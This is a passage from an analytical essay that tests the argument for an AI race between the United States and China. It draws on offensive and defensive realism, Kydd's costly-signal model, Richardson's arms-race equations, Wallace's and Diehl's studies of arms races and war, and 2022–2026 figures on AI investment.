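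It is unclear how close this is. "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) found that AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks. Models have improved greatly since. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher threshold for new ones. Fearon adds that making and delivering an agent on a large scale has also been an obstacle, but that a pathogen able to spread on its own would remove it.

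The danger that a lone attacker could use AI to cause an epidemic is a poor reason for a race between states. Getting ahead of China does not stop an attacker who uses a stolen or freely downloadable model, and an epidemic would hurt both countries. Fearon thinks the two governments may share an interest in controls, as Washington and Moscow did in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but he expects controls to be much harder because the same research has peaceful uses.

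### What general-purpose models do to the distinction

| Contest | Who has the advantage | Can outsiders tell defense from attack? | Closest of Jervis's worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | Defense, in the sense that retaliation survives | Partly: submarine-hunting forces and city defenses are visible threats | Defense ahead; forces partly distinguishable |
| Conventional war | Probably defense; attack against exposed bases | Rarely | Defense ahead; forces look alike |
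| Cyberattack | Attack until owners patch; perhaps defense after heavy searching | Hardly ever | Offense ahead; forces look alike |
| Biology | Attack | Hardly: the same tools help to make vaccines | Offense ahead, but the danger is shared |

The third column is more worrying, because offensive AI is hard to tell from defensive AI. A fort is defensive because it cannot move, but anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI model and run it anywhere. When a model finds a flaw in a program so that its owner can fix it, it has also found a way into everyone else's copy. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so intertwined, and often so alike in function, that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

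Jervis's test for tanks gives a similar answer. Both the United States and China would want powerful general models even if the other had none, because the models have many other uses. Owning one is therefore weak evidence of a country's aims. An aggressor could also imitate a peaceful state. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) notes that this is why "offensive realists", who expect states to seek power at each other's expense, think it hopeless to infer intentions from military posture.

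Rivals can still get some warning from signs outside the software. A model cannot take territory without drones, missiles and ships, and Fearon points out that putting even a brilliant design to use takes factories, training and thousands of small decisions. Outsiders can count launchers and photograph shipyards. They can also see whether a country uses its AI to harden its own networks and warning systems, or to build submarine-hunting forces that would threaten a rival's deterrent. Vaynman and Volpe want governments and companies to add to these signs by requiring military AI to run on separate hardware or carry verifiable marks.

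## Must states that want only security compete?

Fear of a rival does not by itself establish the fifth premise, that we must build as fast as we can. A frightened state could also strengthen its defenses, look for allies or offer the rival a bargain, so an advocate has to show that racing would protect it better. Realists, who explain international politics by anarchy and power, disagree about this. Offensive realists hold that a state is safest with as much power as it can get, while defensive realists hold that beyond some point more power makes it less safe.

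### Mearsheimer's case for more power

John Mearsheimer gave the fullest statement of offensive realism in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer’s World*, lists the book's five assumptions:

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Great powers have some ability to attack each other.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival is a great power's primary goal.
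5. Great powers act rationally.

Mearsheimer's argument doesn't require states to be greedy. He reasons that a state is safest if it is the strongest, because it might be attacked, has nobody to protect it and cannot be sure of its neighbors' intentions. He thinks nobody can say how much power is enough, and an amount that is enough today may not be enough later. He concludes that a state should take every good opportunity to gain power until it is a hegemon, the only great power in its region. He counts the United States as the only modern state to have done this.

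Reassurance fails for the same reason. Even if a rival could prove that it is peaceful today, its next leader might not be, and a state that had relaxed in the meantime might not be able to catch up. In an interview for *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer said that Kenneth Waltz, the leading defensive realist, was wrong to think that anarchy and the wish to survive are enough to make states compete. In Mearsheimer's view, states must also be unable to be sure of each other's intentions. His theory therefore depends heavily on the second premise of the sample argument.

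But Snyder points out that Waltz and most other realists would accept nearly all of Mearsheimer's five assumptions without concluding that states must be aggressive. To get that conclusion, Mearsheimer also has to assume that states value extra security very highly, however much they already have. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, objects that being a hegemon may be safe, but trying to become one is dangerous. Of the five attempts Mearsheimer discusses, four failed (Napoleon's France, Germany twice, and Japan) and usually ruined the state that made them. The fifth, by the United States, succeeded against unusually weak neighbors.

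### Why restraint can be self-interested

Waltz thought that in international politics "success leads to failure", a line that Mearsheimer (2009) quotes and then criticizes in *Reckless States and Realism*. When one state becomes too strong, others build up their own forces or ally against it, which theorists call balancing. The state therefore gains enemies along with power. For this reason, Waltz advised states to seek an "appropriate" amount of power and to care most about keeping their position.

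Charles Glaser went further in his 1994 article *Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help*, arguing that a state with no one to rescue it can help itself by limiting arms. Competing is risky too, because a state may lose an arms race, or win it and be left with a frightened and more dangerous rival. George Washington University's 2012 summary of Glaser's theory puts the state's own motives first among the things it should consider before choosing. A government that talks of dominance therefore has to ask whether security is all it wants.

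One of Mearsheimer's two replies is that balancing often fails. The other powers stood by while Prussia won three wars between 1864 and 1870 and became Germany. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States did not contain Hitler in the 1930s, and in 1941 he came close to knocking the Soviet Union out of the war. Rome and the Ch'in dynasty in ancient China became hegemons.

Mearsheimer's other reply, in *Realists as Idealists* (2011), accepts Glaser's view that states have often behaved recklessly. The first state to practice restraint would then be surrounded by states that might not. Reckless states are hard to deter, and the restrained state's allies might be foolish too. Its best protection would be to become much stronger than every other state, and it should seriously consider preventive war against a rising rival. In 2009 Mearsheimer applied this reasoning to China, arguing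 that if Waltz is right about how often states are reckless, the United States should accept risks to keep its lead.

This is a good argument against disarming unilaterally. But Mearsheimer concedes that going on the offensive would probably make the reckless states more aggressive. Also, if governments are often reckless, an American government might be too, and it would endanger itself by hurrying to build an AI system it may be unable to control.

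He also complains that Glaser tells states what they should do and cannot explain what they have done. Glaser agrees that his theory is prescriptive. But "we must build as fast as we can" is also a claim about what a state should do, so a prescriptive theory is the right kind to test it with. Great powers have often raced, which helps to predict what Washington and Beijing will do but does not show that racing would be wise for either.

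### Acts that a greedy state would not pay for

Restraint is safer for a status-quo state if it can show other states that it isn't greedy. Promises don't show this, because a greedy state would make them too. A costly signal is an act that is worthwhile for a status-quo state but not for a greedy one. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) concludes that such signals can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

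Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, assign numerical payoffs to Kydd's model. Two states interact twice, first over a smaller issue and then over the main one. On the main issue, a status-quo state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from cheating a partner who cooperates, while a greedy state gets 1 and 2 respectively. Either kind gets 0 if both cheat and −1 if it alone cooperates. Payoffs on the first issue are the same, multiplied by its size relative to the main one.

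Suppose each side thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other wants only security, and treats cooperation on the first issue as proof that it does. A state's expected payoffs over both meetings are then:

| Size of first issue | Status-quo state cooperates / cheats first | Greedy state cooperates / cheats first | Who cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the main one | 0.32 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.08 | Both kinds, so it proves nothing |
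| 50% | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | Only the status-quo state |
| 100% | 0 / 0.20 | −0.20 / 0.40 | Neither kind |

If the first issue is too small, a greedy state will also cooperate on it so that it can cheat on the main one, and if it is too large, even a status-quo state will not risk cooperating. In this example, the signal works when the first issue is between 40 and 67 percent of the size of the main one.

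Offensive realists call this the "Goldilocks problem" and say that the right conditions rarely, if ever, occur. Kydd answers that a suitable size for the first issue always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. That is true in the model, but the range of suitable sizes becomes very narrow when trust is low. If each side puts the chance that the other is peaceful at 10 percent, the first issue has to be between 20 and 25 percent of the main one, and real diplomats cannot measure stakes that finely.

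Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, players with peaceful preferences were best at recognizing each other when the first stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust reduced cooperation further. Players often competed even when both would have done better by cooperating.

Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can safely reveal their motives only when defensive forces look different from offensive ones and neither attack nor defense has the advantage. When defense has a strong advantage, every state buys defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives. AI doesn't meet the first condition, since outsiders can rarely tell defensive software from offensive software.

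### Germany and Gorbachev

Both schools cite Germany before 1914 as evidence. Mearsheimer says it was peaceful from 1871 to 1900 because any further expansion would have started a war it would have lost. By 1903 it was the richest state in Europe and had the strongest army, and it soon adopted an aggressive policy. This fits his theory, but Snyder doubts that Germany had secret ambitions during those peaceful decades. A peaceful state cannot be evidence against a theory that explains all peaceful states as waiting for a chance to expand.

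Defensive realists can point out that Germany's aggressive policy drew Britain, France and Russia together against it, and that the war ended in the collapse of the German Empire. Mearsheimer replies that the coalition was too loose to prevent the war. Lieber, who presents evidence that German leaders knowingly fought for control of Europe, adds that this one case largely inspired the main ideas of defensive realism. But his evidence does not show that fighting for control was wise. Although offensive realism better describes what Germany did, defensive realism is the better guide to what it should have done.

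The best evidence that costly signals can reassure a rival comes from the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh 2007) summarizes Kydd's account. In 1985 Gorbachev proposed a halt to nuclear tests and to the deployment of intermediate-range missiles. He gave up little by this, and few Americans changed their minds about him. Later he accepted an American proposal to eliminate those missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan, cut his conventional forces without asking for anything in return, and let anti-communist revolutions succeed in eastern Europe. A leader who planned to dominate Europe would not have given up the troops and allied governments he needed to do it. Most American officials and commentators, from the left to Ronald Reagan, came to believe that he wanted cooperation.

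An offensive realist can answer that an exhausted Soviet Union retreated because it had to. This is hard to test because the acts that revealed Gorbachev's motives also made his country less dangerous, regardless of motive. Americans may have relaxed because they trusted him or because the Soviet Union threatened them less. The Soviet Union also dissolved in 1991, so its example is unlikely to appeal to Chinese leaders.

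Walsh makes a different criticism, that Kydd treats each country as a single decision-maker. The United States agreed to change NATO in ways that would reassure Moscow but offered little economic aid, which arguably mattered more to the Soviet Union. The Democrats who controlled Congress wanted to give more aid, but President George H. W. Bush's administration did not and could block any increase. Similarly, a Chinese signal about AI might convince some American officials without changing American policy if others with a veto had different beliefs or interests.

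### If one winner could take everything

Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applies Mearsheimer's offensive realism to AI and global hegemony. He notes that many people have called for AI that benefits everyone, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed the principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity, but that AI will very likely have a role in war. An offensive realist would expect Bostrom's principle to fail even if every government sincerely agreed with it, because none could count on the others to follow it.

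Mearsheimer thinks global hegemony is virtually impossible because armies have great trouble crossing oceans to attack a defended shore. He makes an exception for a state that could devastate its rivals "without fear of retaliation". Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide that ability. If Aschenbrenner is right, offensive realism would support a bid for global hegemony.

A lasting and decisive lead would also weaken Waltz's reply. Balancing takes time, since other states have to notice the danger, arm and agree to act together. The coalition that defeated Hitler needed years, and it had that time because none of his early victories made him unbeatable. A state that moved from a small lead to an unbeatable one within months would leave other states no time to respond.

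But its rivals would know this in advance, so they would have to act before the leader finished. Starting from defensive realist assumptions, Katzke and Futerman argue that AI could give one state a decisive military advantage only if it improved very suddenly and could defeat nuclear deterrence. If it improved gradually, other states would keep up. If it improved suddenly, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centers and chip factories while it still could.

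They see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- **China has not noticed what superintelligence would mean.** In that case China is not racing, and the main reason to race disappears.
- **The project is secret.** This is unlikely to work, because the project would need huge amounts of power and equipment, and spies would target its staff.
- **China thinks it can win.** In that case the race is close, and the United States has no spare time to make its systems safe.

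Aschenbrenner answers the first of these by saying that China will become aware later, but a head start helps only if China stays unaware until the project is nearly complete, which brings back the problem of secrecy. If China can steal the results, the American lead will not last, but if good security prevents theft, China has more reason to attack.

It is uncertain how likely a lagging state would be to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly went to war, but those players did not risk losing real cities. James Fearon's argument that few leaders would risk a first strike on a nuclear power applies here too. Theft, hacking and covert sabotage are less risky for a laggard and more likely, and some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage would discourage a sprint.

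The two schools therefore disagree less about principles than about facts, many of which are open to investigation:

| Question about AI | Answer that favors offensive realism | Answer that favors defensive realism |
|---|---|---|
| How do gains arrive? | In a sudden leap by one developer | Gradually, with rivals copying them within months |
| Can a leader disarm a nuclear power? | Yes | No, or not for long |
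| How long does a lead last? | Long enough to become permanent | Until others catch up or combine their resources |
| Can rivals stop a project before it is complete? | No | Yes, by attack, theft or sabotage |
| How likely is the builder to lose control? | Very unlikely | Likely enough to outweigh the prize |
| Can outsiders check whether a state is holding back? | No | Yes |

As of late 2026, the evidence on the first three questions favors defensive realism. Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones, and states have many cheap ways to protect their nuclear forces. The main evidence against defensive realism is a forecast that AI will soon speed up its own development, and anyone who accepts that forecast has reason to take offensive realism more seriously. Loss of control over AI matters to both schools. In Mearsheimer's theory, states are rational and expand only when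 the benefits exceed the risks, so even an offensive realist should refuse a bid for power that is likely to destroy the state making it.

Costly signals could help a state that wants to hold back show its intentions, but few of the acts that governments usually offer would qualify. A greedy state would also publish safety research, because it gives up little by doing so. Letting foreign inspectors measure how much computing power the largest data centers use would be a better signal, because it would ruin a plan to race ahead in secret, while a state with no such plan would lose only some privacy and some commercial secrets.

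Kydd's method also requires an issue that states can divide into smaller and larger parts. Two governments could begin by delaying their largest training runs by a month and then move on to longer delays. This works only if neither side would be badly hurt by losing a month. If either believes that superintelligence is close and that the first to build it will win everything, it will consider even the shortest delay too risky as a first step, because that delay could lose it the race.

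## Testing for action and reaction

The fifth premise is the causal claim that we build because they build. It implies that we would build less if the rival did. If we would build at the same rate anyway, the rival is not forcing us to build. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist known for his work on the mathematics of weather, found a way to put such claims into numbers. He began this work while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His main book on the subject, *Arms and Insecurity*, came out in 1960, seven years after he died.

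### Richardson's equations

Let x be one country's level of arms and y its rival's. Richardson supposed that the two levels change like this:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation, dx/dt, is the speed at which the first country's arms grow. Three things determine it:

- **ky, the reaction.** The more arms the rival has, the faster the country builds. The number k measures how strongly it responds.
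- **ax, the fatigue.** The more arms the country already has, the more they cost to keep up, and this slows further building.
- **g, the grievance.** This is what the country would do whatever the level of arms on either side. A dissatisfied country has a positive g, and a contented one has a negative g, or goodwill.

The letters l, b and h are the corresponding parameters for the rival. The claim that two countries are in an arms race is a claim about k and l. If k is zero, the first country's arms do not depend on the rival's.

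The arms race stops where neither level is changing. Setting both left sides to zero gives ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Substituting the second into the first gives the resting point:

x = (bg + kh) ÷ (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) ÷ (ab − kl)

Whether the two countries reach the resting point depends on ab and kl. Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms. The rival then settles l/b units higher, and the first country settles kl/ab units higher in response. Each round of reactions is smaller than the last, and the countries return to the resting point, only if **ab > kl**, meaning that fatigue outweighs fear. If kl is larger, each round is bigger than the last and the race does not settle. (Formally, small disturbances die away only if both solutions of λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0 are negative, which requires ab − kl to be positive.) The cost ratio in offense-defense theory works in much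 the same way.

Suppose two identical countries, with a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, both start with no arms. If k = l = 1, then ab is 4 and kl is 1, and each country's arms settle at (20 + 10) ÷ 3 = 10. If k = l = 2.5, then kl is 6.25, which is more than ab, and both countries' arms grow without limit.

| Arms of each country | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = l = 1 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
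| k = l = 2.5 | 13.0 | 34.4 | 127.8 |

If the reactions stay strong (k = l = 2.5) but both countries have goodwill (g = h = −5), adding the two equations shows that the combined level of arms grows at a rate of half its size minus 10. At exactly 20, the combined level stays constant. From 19, the countries disarm completely in about six years. From 21, they reach about 27 after four years and 168 after ten. Both countries are content in either case, and only the starting point differs. This is the situation Herz and Butterfield described, and Richardson thought that much of what people blame as aggression is "really only defensiveness".

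In the equations, if both countries scrap all their arms but keep their grievances, each begins to rearm at the rate g. An AI pause that left the reasons for racing in place would have the same weakness.

A race is harder to stabilize when more countries take part. With a = 2 and k = 1, a race between two countries settles, but a race among four countries that each react to all the others escalates without limit.

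Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, show that a pair that meets the condition ab > kl can still become unstable if it responds too slowly. For the pair that settles at 10, their formula puts the longest stable delay at about half a year. With a longer delay, the two levels swing up and down more and more widely. This happens because each country in their model is slow to feel the cost of its own arms as well as to react to its rival. If only the reaction to its rival were delayed, the pair would still settle.

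### Richardson's test on the years before 1914

Richardson tested his equations on the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, from Florida State University, reproduce his data and method. He assumed that the two alliances were alike, so that k = l and a = b, and added the two equations together. He treated trade between the alliances as a measure of cooperation, subtracted it from their arms, and assumed that it stayed constant. The model then predicts that the yearly rise in the combined budget, plotted against the budget itself, will fall on a straight line.

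| Period | Average combined budget (£m) | Actual rise (£m) | Rise on Richardson's line (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1910–11 | 209.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| 1912–13 | 263.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

Richardson called the fit "marvelously good". The line has a slope of about 0.73 and reaches zero at about £195 million, which he took as the amount of arms spending that goodwill between the alliances could have offset. They spent £199 million in 1909. On this reading, Europe was like the two countries that start at 21 instead of 19, and slightly lower spending might have prevented the race.

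The evidence is much weaker than the fit suggests. Richardson had only four data points and chose the slope and the balance point to fit them. He also picked a period that he knew had ended in war.

A more basic problem is that the slope measures only k − a. A slope of 0.73 could mean that k is 1 and a is 0.27, and the alliances were reacting to each other. It could also mean that k is zero and each budget was growing by itself, for instance because the army and its suppliers grew more influential as they got bigger. Adding the two sides together removes the information needed to distinguish these cases.

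The equations fit the separate budgets less well. Between 1909 and 1912 France and Russia raised their spending from £115 million to £145 million, while Germany's rose only from £63 million to £68 million. German spending then rose to £95 million in a single year. Germany may have been reacting late, but the equations do not predict three years of slow growth followed by a sharp rise.

### Why later fits have often failed

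Economists and political scientists have since estimated the equations for many pairs of countries. Smith (2020) reviews this work in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* and finds limited evidence of stable reactions between rivals' military spending.

He describes an "identification problem", in which different causes produce the same figures. Arms on both sides can grow steadily because each country has a military-industrial complex, or because both are responding to a third country. Some scholars think causes inside each country explain most arming. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas called the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false."

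The coefficients also change over time. India and Pakistan were among the clearest cases of action and reaction, with fairly stable reactions in their military spending from 1962 to 1997. The pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both countries openly became nuclear powers. A k estimated from one period may therefore be useless in the next.

Researchers must also choose what to count, which exchange rate to use, how long a reaction takes and which other causes to include. Smith notes that they can keep trying alternatives until the result confirms what they already believed. In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues tested the model on a different kind of data, news reports of hostile acts in the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1998 to 2000. One important prediction failed, and they concluded that the equations are of limited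 use for explaining how conflicts escalate.

Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models states that do stop to think. Two equal states decide in each period whether to build one unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If the states value each other's territory enough to need deterring and the build-up isn't too expensive, they build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other adds none, and then they stop.

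| Advantage an attacker needs (m) | Units each state builds before stopping |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |
| 1 to 1 | Never stops |

In Fearon's model, both states build in every period for a while, which looks like a runaway race, but they stop without an agreement once both have built enough. Each builds because it expects the other to build now, not in response to what the other did last year, so a statistical test for delayed reactions could find none even though the rivalry explains every purchase. If the costs of reaching a stable level are too high, the states may fight at the outset. Greed and an advantage for attackers make this more likely.

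### What past races led to

The naval race between Britain and Germany is one of the clearest cases of reaction, because British governments publicly stated their rule for the size of the navy. Since 1889 Britain had aimed for a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. German laws of 1898 and 1900 provided for a large battle fleet, to be built over many years. After Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, which made older battleships obsolete, Germany raised its building rate in 1908 to four big ships a year. The British government had planned four for 1909, but after a public campaign with the slogan "we want eight, and we won't wait", it ordered eight.

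Germany's naval buildup fits the equations less well. Its naval laws fixed a building schedule years in advance, partly to keep parliament from cutting it, and the fleet had enthusiastic supporters in industry and the middle class. Fatigue then slowed the race, and from 1912 the German army had a stronger claim on funding.

The two countries' targets also help to explain why the race was hard to settle. In 1912 Britain adopted a new standard of 60 percent more of the new battleships than Germany. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German program, had wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. These goals were narrowly incompatible, because two rivals can both be satisfied only if the product of the ratios they want is at most 1, and 1.6 × 0.67 is 1.07. In 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept a ratio of 16 to 10, which was what Britain wanted. By then the race was fading, and the war of 1914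 began with a quarrel in the Balkans, though the race had helped to turn Britain against Germany.

Richardson also found that a race always settles when both states want only to close the gap between them. But in AI, if American leaders insist on a lead and Chinese leaders insist on parity, the product of the two multiples is more than 1, and only fatigue can stop the race. It could settle if Chinese leaders would accept being a few months behind.

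In 1979, Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre used, published the best-known statistical study of arms races and war. He examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 to see which had followed an arms race.

| | Became wars | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race beforehand | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| No arms race beforehand | 3 | 68 | 71 |

In Wallace's data, 82 percent of disputes that followed an arms race became wars, against 4 percent of the others. The result attracted a lot of attention during the campaigns for nuclear disarmament, and then a lot of criticism. Wallace had split the two world wars into many pairs of countries, which he counted as separate cases. His index multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so one country arming very fast could produce a high score even if its opponent was hardly arming.

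The political scientist Paul Diehl corrected for these problems in 1983, and the link between arms races and war disappeared. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides became wars, and about 77 percent of the wars had no such build-up beforehand. Later studies concluded that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances. Susan Sample's work suggests that nuclear weapons may reduce the danger. Scholars still disagree about whether arms races help to cause wars or are just a symptom of the hostility that causes them.

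Richardson noted that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he thought the historians might have missed some.

Several arms races ended peacefully. Britain and France competed over warships from 1840 until the 1860s without fighting each other. Argentina and Chile built rival fleets in the 1890s and agreed to limit them in 1902. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. So even if the AI competition turned out to be a real arms race, history would not show that war was likely.

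### What x and y would be for AI

To test a race claim about AI, someone has to choose what to measure.

| Candidate | Why it would suit | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending on military AI | Closest to Richardson's budgets | China does not publish it, and American totals depend on what counts as AI |
| Companies' capital spending | Large firms report it every quarter | It includes ordinary cloud services and warehouses |
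| Stocks of advanced chips | Closest to what countries can actually train and run | Companies rarely disclose them |

*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, favors the last kind of measure. It describes the competition between the United States and China as mainly a "latent" arms race over chips, computing power, industrial capacity and talent.

In Richardson's equations for arms budgets, one country can affect another's arms only by frightening it into building more. But American export limits reduce China's chips directly. A researcher using a simple estimate could therefore find that American efforts lower Chinese ones and conclude that China isn't reacting, when it may be reacting as hard as it can.

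Equal spending may also buy different things in the two countries. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, while China's low rate of cloud adoption makes it harder to spread upgrades. A data center that is part of a global sales network is not closely comparable to one that serves a national industrial policy.

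### What the 2024–2026 figures show

Companies' capital spending is the only candidate measure with good figures. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Their forecast for 2026, based mostly on the companies' guidance, is $755 billion.

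These figures look just like those from an arms race. Repeating Richardson's calculation on them gives a line with a slope of about 0.79 that reaches zero at about $99 billion.

| Period | Average spending ($bn) | Actual rise ($bn) | Rise on the line ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 188 | 76 | 71 |
| 2024–25 | 303.5 | 155 | 162 |
| 2025–26 (forecast) | 568 | 374 | 372 |

The fit is about as good as Richardson's and the slope is almost the same, but the data contain no Chinese company. The five firms might be reacting to each other, to China, or to customer demand they can't meet. Three points can't prove much, but they do show that a good fit is weak evidence of what drives the spending. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) makes the inference that Smith warns against when it treats the jump in spending since 2023 as the start of "an AI infrastructure race".

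Tencent and Alibaba together spent about 120 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅. They spent 131.9 billion yuan in the third quarter, or about $19 billion at seven yuan to the dollar, according to *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026), on the financial site 金融界. Four American companies spent over $210 billion that quarter, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the industry's spending.

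American spending on AI is hard to explain as a reaction to Chinese spending. The 虎嗅 article estimates that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance together may be spending nearly 150 billion yuan a quarter on AI, or about $86 billion a year. American spending is set to rise by $374 billion in 2026. If China were the whole cause, American spending would have to rise by more than four dollars in a single year for each dollar the three Chinese firms spend.

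American companies could be reacting to something other than Chinese spending. DeepSeek's reasoning model alarmed them because it was cheap. An advocate who argues this would have to use the quality of Chinese models as y in the equations, and then explain why American companies responded to a cheap model by spending more.

A Chinese reaction to American spending is more plausible, because the smaller side has more to catch up on. But Alibaba's spending fell by about 25 percent between the second and third quarters, while the four American companies' spending rose by 22 percent. One quarter's figures are weak evidence, because purchases are uneven from quarter to quarter. Chip supply probably limits Alibaba's spending too. Sean (2026) reports in the newsletter article *Alibaba Cloud* that the company may scale back its building plans until its own chips are ready.

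### Rivals, customers, investors and costs

No one appears to have published an estimate of how much American AI investment responds to China's, or vice versa. The investment figures do allow some rough checks, because each possible cause of investment should produce a different pattern.

Companies usually say they are spending to meet customer demand. If so, spending should rise where capacity is sold out. Microsoft's chief financial officer said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply," as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Microsoft's cloud revenue had grown by 48 percent in a year, and Google's had more than doubled. Alibaba also cited customer demand. Fitzgerald, who counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they present results, recorded no mentions at Amazon or Google. Executives tell investors what investors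 want to hear, so the revenue is better evidence of demand than their statements.

**Investors** should act as Richardson's fatigue term, and there are signs of fatigue. The four American companies' free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell by 70 percent in a year. Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13 percent in a day after its October results, and Amazon's fell by about 7 percent. Yet both companies kept their spending plans for 2026 and expect to spend more in 2027. Like the slow countries in Faria and Martynyuk's model, they can't respond quickly to the burden of their own spending. Google alone has promised $924 billion of future purchases.

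If computing gets cheaper, companies may buy more of it because projects that were too expensive become worthwhile. If chips get more expensive, spending rises even if companies buy the same number. Alibaba gave higher component prices as one reason for its high second-quarter spending. The test should therefore measure computing power as well as spending.

The case for reaction is strongest among competitors within the same country. The 虎嗅 article argues that the three big Chinese companies cannot easily stop within a year, because whoever stops first falls behind. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, makes the same argument about large firms in general, since falling behind could destroy a company, while spending too much only costs it money. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) calls cloud companies' investment "partly defensive", since a company that holds back may lose its customers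 and its partnerships with AI developers.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, have tried to estimate the size of this effect. Their paper *The AI investment race* (2026) models companies competing for a few dominant positions and finds that they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be efficient. The bank's annual report warns that intense competition could lead firms to over-commit resources "with still uncertain returns" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

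But the 1.5 comes from a model that assumes a contest and is then matched to company accounts. Wachter and Wachter match a model without a contest to the same kind of accounts. In their model, companies invest more because AI has made their capital about 2.7 times as productive. Both models can reproduce the boom, so the boom cannot show which is right, and Smith's identification problem applies here too.

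Whether the companies are mainly reacting to each other matters for the race argument, because if they are, their government could slow them all down at once. A runaway race between companies would also end differently from one between armies because, as Wachter and Wachter point out, the companies risk bankruptcy if their profits do not grow enough.

A better test would look for events that changed one side's prospects without changing the other's customers. The American chip restrictions may be one such event. When Washington tightened them in October 2022, Chinese companies' prospects got worse. Spending by the five American firms was flat the following year, which is consistent with a reaction to China, but the firms were also cutting costs after the pandemic. ChatGPT also came out a month after the restrictions, and the firms' spending rose sharply in 2024 while the restrictions were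 still in force. Researchers can also check whether American companies revise their plans each time the rules are loosened and China can buy more chips.

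## Does speed force a first strike or a handover to machines?

The sixth premise of the sample argument is that checks that take time, including human approval, must go. The assumption is that anyone who waits for a person to decide may lose the chance to respond. Nuclear strategists faced this problem in the 1950s, when long-range bombers and missiles made it possible to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. A country whose forces are vulnerable in this way can strike first, or it can arrange its response in advance so that nobody has to decide in a hurry. Schelling and other strategists preferred building forces that could survive an attack, so that the country could wait before responding.

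### The householder and the burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either of them may fire in self-defense. Striking first because an attack seems imminent is called pre-emption, as distinct from preventive war, which responds to a more distant threat.

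How much fear it takes to start a war depends on what each side stands to lose. Suppose each side loses nothing if peace holds, 2 if it strikes first, 10 if it is struck first, and 6 if both strike at once. If p is the chance that the other side is about to strike, a side that waits loses 10p on average. A side that strikes loses 6 if the other was about to strike and 2 if it was not, which averages 2 + 4p. Striking is better when 10p is more than 2 + 4p, so when p is above one-third.

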